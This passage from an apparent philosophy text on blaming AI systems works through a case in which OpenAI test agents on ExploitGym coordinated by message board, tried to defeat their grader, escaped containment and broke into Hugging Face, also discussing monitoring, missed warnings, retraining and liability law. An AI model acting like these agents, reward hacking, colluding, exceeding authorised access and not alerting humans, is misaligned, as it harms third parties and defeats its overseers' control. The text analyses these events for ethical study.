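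The approach faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, such as adults with intellectual disabilities, and loosening the rule to include all of them may let in machines that don't belong. Behdadi and Munthe admit that they don't know how serious this problem is.

They also suggest that, when we are unsure, it is better to treat something as a moral agent by mistake than to exclude a real one. This seems too quick, because although excluding a real moral agent denies it the standing it deserves, including a machine by mistake may let the people who should answer for it escape responsibility, as Schmitz and Bryson fear. We also still need to ask the old question of what a machine can do, because whether to accept the kitchen agent's word depends on whether it can keep it.

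### Would blame still do its work?

Altehenger and Menges also focus on the practice of blame rather than on the machine. They list six things blame does for us and ask which it could still do if we blamed an AI system.

| What blame does | Would it work on an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Gives the guilty what they deserve | No, because blame doesn't hurt it |
| Changes future behaviour | Yes, if the system can learn from blame |
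| Starts a conversation about what was wrong | Not yet with the system itself, but among people |
| Protests against bad treatment | Yes |
| Signals what the blamer stands for | Yes |
| Adjusts a relationship | Yes |

They don't regret losing retribution, since they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer. For correction, they imagine a system that passes complaints to a human supervisor, who then changes its priorities, or one that learns from a database of complaints. They think a machine might even be easier to correct than a person, because it wouldn't give in to temptation or blame somebody else. The blackmail experiment suggests that the claim about temptation may be optimistic.

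In 2024, they doubted that anyone could have a real moral conversation with a language model, because it couldn't explain how it had reached its decision. But people often discuss the wrongs of the dead, who can't explain themselves either, and learn from it. Protest doesn't require the wrongdoer to listen either. Pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that endangers them to save its passengers time, and show one another that their safety matters. Someone who sees a robot waiter serve white customers first can speak up to show the other customers that she is on their side.

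The last item comes from Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone partly means changing one's relationship with them. Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens became careless about planning the staff's work, his employer might give the job to somebody else. Similarly, if an AI system did the planning and started to neglect it, its users would stop relying on it. Donors may also give less to a charity that has misused their money.

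Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They separate this from whether the systems are blameworthy. It makes sense to blame something if blame would still serve enough of its useful functions. Something is blameworthy if it is morally responsible for what it did, and blame is fully appropriate only in that case. We normally avoid blaming people who aren't blameworthy because it hurts them unfairly. If blame can't hurt an AI system, that reason for not blaming it doesn't apply.

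The distinction is useful, but the argument proves less than it seems to. If the fridge ruins dinner because its manufacturer skimped on the compressor, the family can protest, show their guests that they disapprove of shoddy work and never buy that brand again. Blame would do all of this even though the fridge is not an agent of any kind. Altehenger and Menges apply their argument only to intentional agents, yet hardly any of the functions they list require one. So the list may show that complaining loudly about machines is useful without showing that *blaming* them is, if blame involves thinking that the machine should have known better.

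Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can distract people from a designer or company that is at fault. They reply that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit is absent and a victim needs support at once. In the second case, though, a bystander could support the victim just as well by saying that the company should never have let the machine do that. The jurors' shift of fault from an AI system to its user or victim suggests that it matters whether the bystander blames the machine or the company.

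The family can still tell the kitchen agent that the stew was their dinner and that it should have checked the calendar. If the agent has a memory, this may well stop it from repeating the mistake, and the family don't need to believe that it deserved the telling-off.

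## Judging harm done by AI agents

The kitchen agent is imaginary, but AI agents have done real harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. We can work through the same decisions for this case as for the lost stew.

The tests, called ExploitGym, measure how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use it to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do.

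METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's agreement. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

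The agents copied private code and data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to tests like ExploitGym, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Did the agents malfunction?

OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a flaw by its own efforts. If an agent gets the flag some other way, OpenAI can't learn this from the result, just as a teacher can't learn what a pupil knows from a copied exam paper.

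Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its incident report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. By Baker's definition, a thing doesn't malfunction when it fails to do something physically impossible, so we can't call these agents faulty for not solving their tasks. But they also broke into another company, and we need to know whether that was a malfunction.

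Theories of function that give the same answer for an ordinary fridge differ here. If a thing's function depends on what its designers intended, the agents went wrong, because OpenAI intended them to use the flaw they were given. If it depends on a history of selection, the answer is less clear, because training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the research model's training runs, agents also probed outside the limits of their tasks more and more often. So the July agents were partly doing what training had selected for.

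Millikan could reply that the training also has a function, which comes from OpenAI's intentions, and that the training malfunctioned whenever it rewarded cheating. This seems right, and it would mean the first fault was in the process that made the agents. Engineers call the result *reward hacking*, earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

The agents pursued their task inefficiently, so it would be wrong to say that they pursued it too well. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent the next few days trying to get around that check.

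### What were they trying to do?

The agents' mistake is some of the best evidence that they had beliefs and goals in List's minimal sense. If we knew only what would earn a pass, we would expect them to submit the flag and stop. To predict what they actually did, we have to mention how they misunderstood the grader, just as we have to mention where the dog last saw the stew.

The agents' behaviour also has the unity that Bennett looks for. Some agents tried to swap the program they had been given for an easier one. Others tried to fake the records of what they had done, or to find out how the grader worked. These actions have little in common except that each might have led to a pass on an impossible task. When one approach failed, the agents tried another.

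The two reports describe the goal of the break-in differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. They used AI to sort the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' past attempts. Most had both aims, so the reports conflict less than they seem to.

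It is harder to say who had these goals. Each agent was a separate run of a model, but some agents gave others jobs, and an agent could veto a plan. A few risked their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. One agreed to end its run for an experiment after others pressed it to, though it had a lot of working time left. We could treat the whole group as an agent, as List and Pettit treat a company, or we could say that each run had picked up a habit of cooperating, which OpenAI thinks came from training models to work in teams. The records support goals at both levels, and we don't have to choose between them to see that the break-in, unlike the fridge's warming, was not an accident.

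### Did they know they had crossed a line?

At first it seemed that the agents might not have known they were cheating. Fortune (2026) reported this possibility in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also said that the agents had no malicious intent.

The agents' recorded reasoning contradicts the suggestion that they didn't know the break-in was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the records Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often said that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that the break-in was part of the test. But more than 90% of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours soon joined the attack. One of them admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should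 continue."

Lack of malice does little to excuse AI agents that cause harm. A guest who takes a family's stew because he is hungry has no malice either, and the family can still resent his indifference.

The limits did sometimes affect how an agent behaved. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

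Most of the agents therefore resemble the guest who admits that he should leave the stew and takes it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the agents' responses to moral reasons form a pattern we can understand. An agent that helps break into a company but objects to a polite email asking a researcher for data has an odd sense of proportion. Some people do too, such as a burglar who hates to manipulate anyone in person. But the agent may just have learned to avoid anything that resembles a well-known kind of manipulation, whatever else it is doing.

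An agent can also know that something is out of scope without knowing that it wrongs somebody. The agents had been told that only one method would count, and many of them treated this as a fact about the grader to work around. A few used the word "ethical", but the records don't show whether these agents saw Hugging Face's interests as a reason to stop or had only learned which words usually go with a refusal.

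OpenAI later measured how often a model working on ExploitGym attacked systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. So a change in instructions can greatly change what a model does, which we couldn't say of a fridge. But a dog also behaves differently after a command. In July OpenAI had locked away the research model that did most of the damage, so the result may not hold for that model.

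There are other reasons for caution. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that the reading agents had lied. They spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the research model, and had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose in training. A model's written reasoning also isn't always what produces its actions. Here, the reasoning and several days of behaviour fit together well enough to show what the agents in the attack were trying to do, but they don't show that those agents understood why it was wrong.

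### "The test was badly set up"

Suppose a host organises a treasure hunt and forgets to hide the treasure. That gives a guest a good excuse for coming back with nothing, but not for breaking into the house next door to look for it, even if he is right that there is nothing to find in the garden.

The impossible tasks excuse the agents in the same limited way. They explain why an agent failed, but they don't show that it respected Hugging Face after all, as a full excuse would.

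The grading may have encouraged cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent that expected to fail therefore had nothing to lose by cheating, and Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. We would call this a temptation if a person faced it, and we rarely excuse people much for giving in to temptation.

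The plea "Training had rewarded it for this" is different, and looks more like an exemption. Perhaps training left the research model unable to give any weight to outsiders, as upbringing did to JoJo, the dictator's son. One agent's refusal to take part is evidence against a complete inability, but it is thin evidence because there were hundreds of agents. And if the model, like the fridge, cannot have obligations, it needs no exemption.

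So the bad test doesn't excuse the break-in, and we don't know enough to say whether the agents need an exemption. But OpenAI itself set up the test that it says was done badly.

### Repairing, retraining and locking away

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the tests and began rebuilding the systems that the agents had damaged. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all the models in the research family, and on 25 July it stopped all training based on the model responsible. It found one more version from the family and shut that down on 29 July. It moved the models into restricted storage. It plans to train later models against unauthorised access and to use other software to monitor their reasoning for signs of trouble.

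Rebuilding the systems was ordinary repair. Locking the model away protects people without requiring a verdict, and the town of Savigny could have done the same with its dangerous sow instead of putting her on trial. The new training is less like training a dog than it sounds, because an owner trains the same dog that ate the stew, while most of the July agents had stopped running by the 12th and will never learn from what happened. OpenAI is correcting their successors, much as a breeder tries to get better-tempered puppies.

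OpenAI took what Strawson would call the objective attitude rather than blaming the model, and it is hard to see what else it could usefully have done. Blaming the model would also make it unclear whose character we were judging. The agent that refused to join in probably ran on the same model as most of those that did the damage. If we give it credit for refusing, then by Delon's objection to Rowlands we should also be ready to blame the others. But we would then be calling one model both decent and ruthless, depending on which of its runs we read.

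METR wants AI companies to keep track of incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, escape from test environments or fake results, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already counted 44 such cases involving agents from major developers. Its proposed response is neither repair nor blame, and resembles the work of air crash investigators, who ask what would prevent the next crash and leave guilt to the courts.

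### What OpenAI could have known

We can judge OpenAI as we judged the dog's owner, by what it had reason to expect. It had several signs of what its agents might do.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | Leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the messages in early July. |
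| 27 June | An alarm led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board and probing the network. | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 4–6 July | A shared system failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. | OpenAI rebuilt the system and closed the gap the agents had used. |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted the tests. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

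The decision of 27 June looks poor even if we imagine that the same choices ended harmlessly, as we should, because hindsight can make any decision look careless. Agents were already outside the limits that OpenAI had set for them, and the test was designed to bring out their skill at breaking into systems. In OpenAI's favour, it fixed the weakness it found in July and told the software's maker, and the agents then got out through another weakness that nobody had known about. But OpenAI also had a way to monitor what models write as they reason, which it had mostly used on agents that write code for its staff. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

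This looks like negligence by the company, even if no single employee was very careless. One team saw the messages in May, other people decided about the tests, and nobody connected the two. If a company can be an agent, as List and Pettit think, it can also fail to take care that it could have taken.

The break-in was easier because some users had left their Hugging Face credentials where anyone could find them, and because Hugging Face's own software had flaws. But a householder with a weak lock isn't to blame for a burglary, and the mock jurors showed how easily people blame a victim.

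On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. IBTimes UK reports that he accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 cases public. It also describes a September training run that continued for two hours after OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent outside its limits. Bonta wants a court order, measures to end the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. No court has tested his claims yet. To win, he will have to show what the company did or failed to do, but he won't need to prove anything about the minds of its agents.

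### When nobody seems to be to blame

If the warnings had never come, it would be harder to say who was at fault. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can open a *responsibility gap*. His argument is roughly this:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it or foresee what it would do.
2. When a machine goes on learning, there may be nobody who can do either.
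3. The machine can't be responsible itself.
4. Therefore, there may be nobody who is responsible for the harm it does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers couldn't predict the decision to bomb them, the officer who sent the aircraft didn't make that decision, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

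John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people who have suffered a wrong usually want to see somebody punished. As machines do more of the harm, there will more often be nobody who deserves the punishment. He calls this a retribution gap, and one of his worries is that people will punish a scapegoat.

Negligence closes much of the gap, because the first premise requires people to foresee too much. The dog's owner can be negligent without predicting which chair it will climb on. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but by July the company had good reason to expect that some agents would try to get out and might succeed. It could have taken precautions against such attempts in general.

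This reply works only if someone had reason to expect trouble. On 8 May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some links it needed, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet. If it had succeeded and hurt someone, OpenAI could have claimed to be surprised more plausibly than after a later incident, although researchers had known for a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards. Each such incident makes it harder for developers to say they couldn't have foreseen the next.

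Another reply is that people can close the responsibility gap by agreeing in advance who will answer for a machine. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Deborah Johnson, who denies that computers can be moral agents, argues that a gap isn't inevitable, because people decide which duties come with making and using a machine.

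Accepting a duty in advance settles who has to explain and pay, but it doesn't make that person blameworthy. If a host promises to replace anything her dog breaks and it breaks a guest's vase, she owes the guest a new one, but she has done nothing wrong unless she refuses to buy it. So nobody may deserve blame for some harm, as when a well-made fridge fails. We can accept that if victims get help and someone has to prevent a repetition. It would be much worse if a company released a machine because its unpredictability protected the company from blame, but that would itself be wrong, and we could blame the company for it.

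### How the law classes the harm

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court can consider how the product may change as it learns. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless. If the technology makes this proof too difficult, a court can presume a defect that seems likely.

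This is a functional judgement with legal consequences. Like the deodand, it makes somebody pay without treating the thing as guilty, but the payment depends on the damage, not the thing's value. It would also close part of the responsibility gap, since a maker can owe compensation even when nobody has been negligent. However, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

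The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, not companies, and because OpenAI had never put the research model on the market. A company in that position has to rely on other law, such as negligence.

California has dealt with the responsibility gap more directly. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI there, OpenAI couldn't answer that its agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

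Both laws assume that a person or company is responsible for the machine. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* warns that this may not always be so. An agent that earned its own money, rented its own computers and copied itself to stay running would leave no operator for a court to penalise. The July agents were not like this, because somebody else paid for every machine they used. Even if an agent did pay its own way, someone would have started it, and that person could be as much to blame as an owner who lets a dangerous dog out and then moves away.
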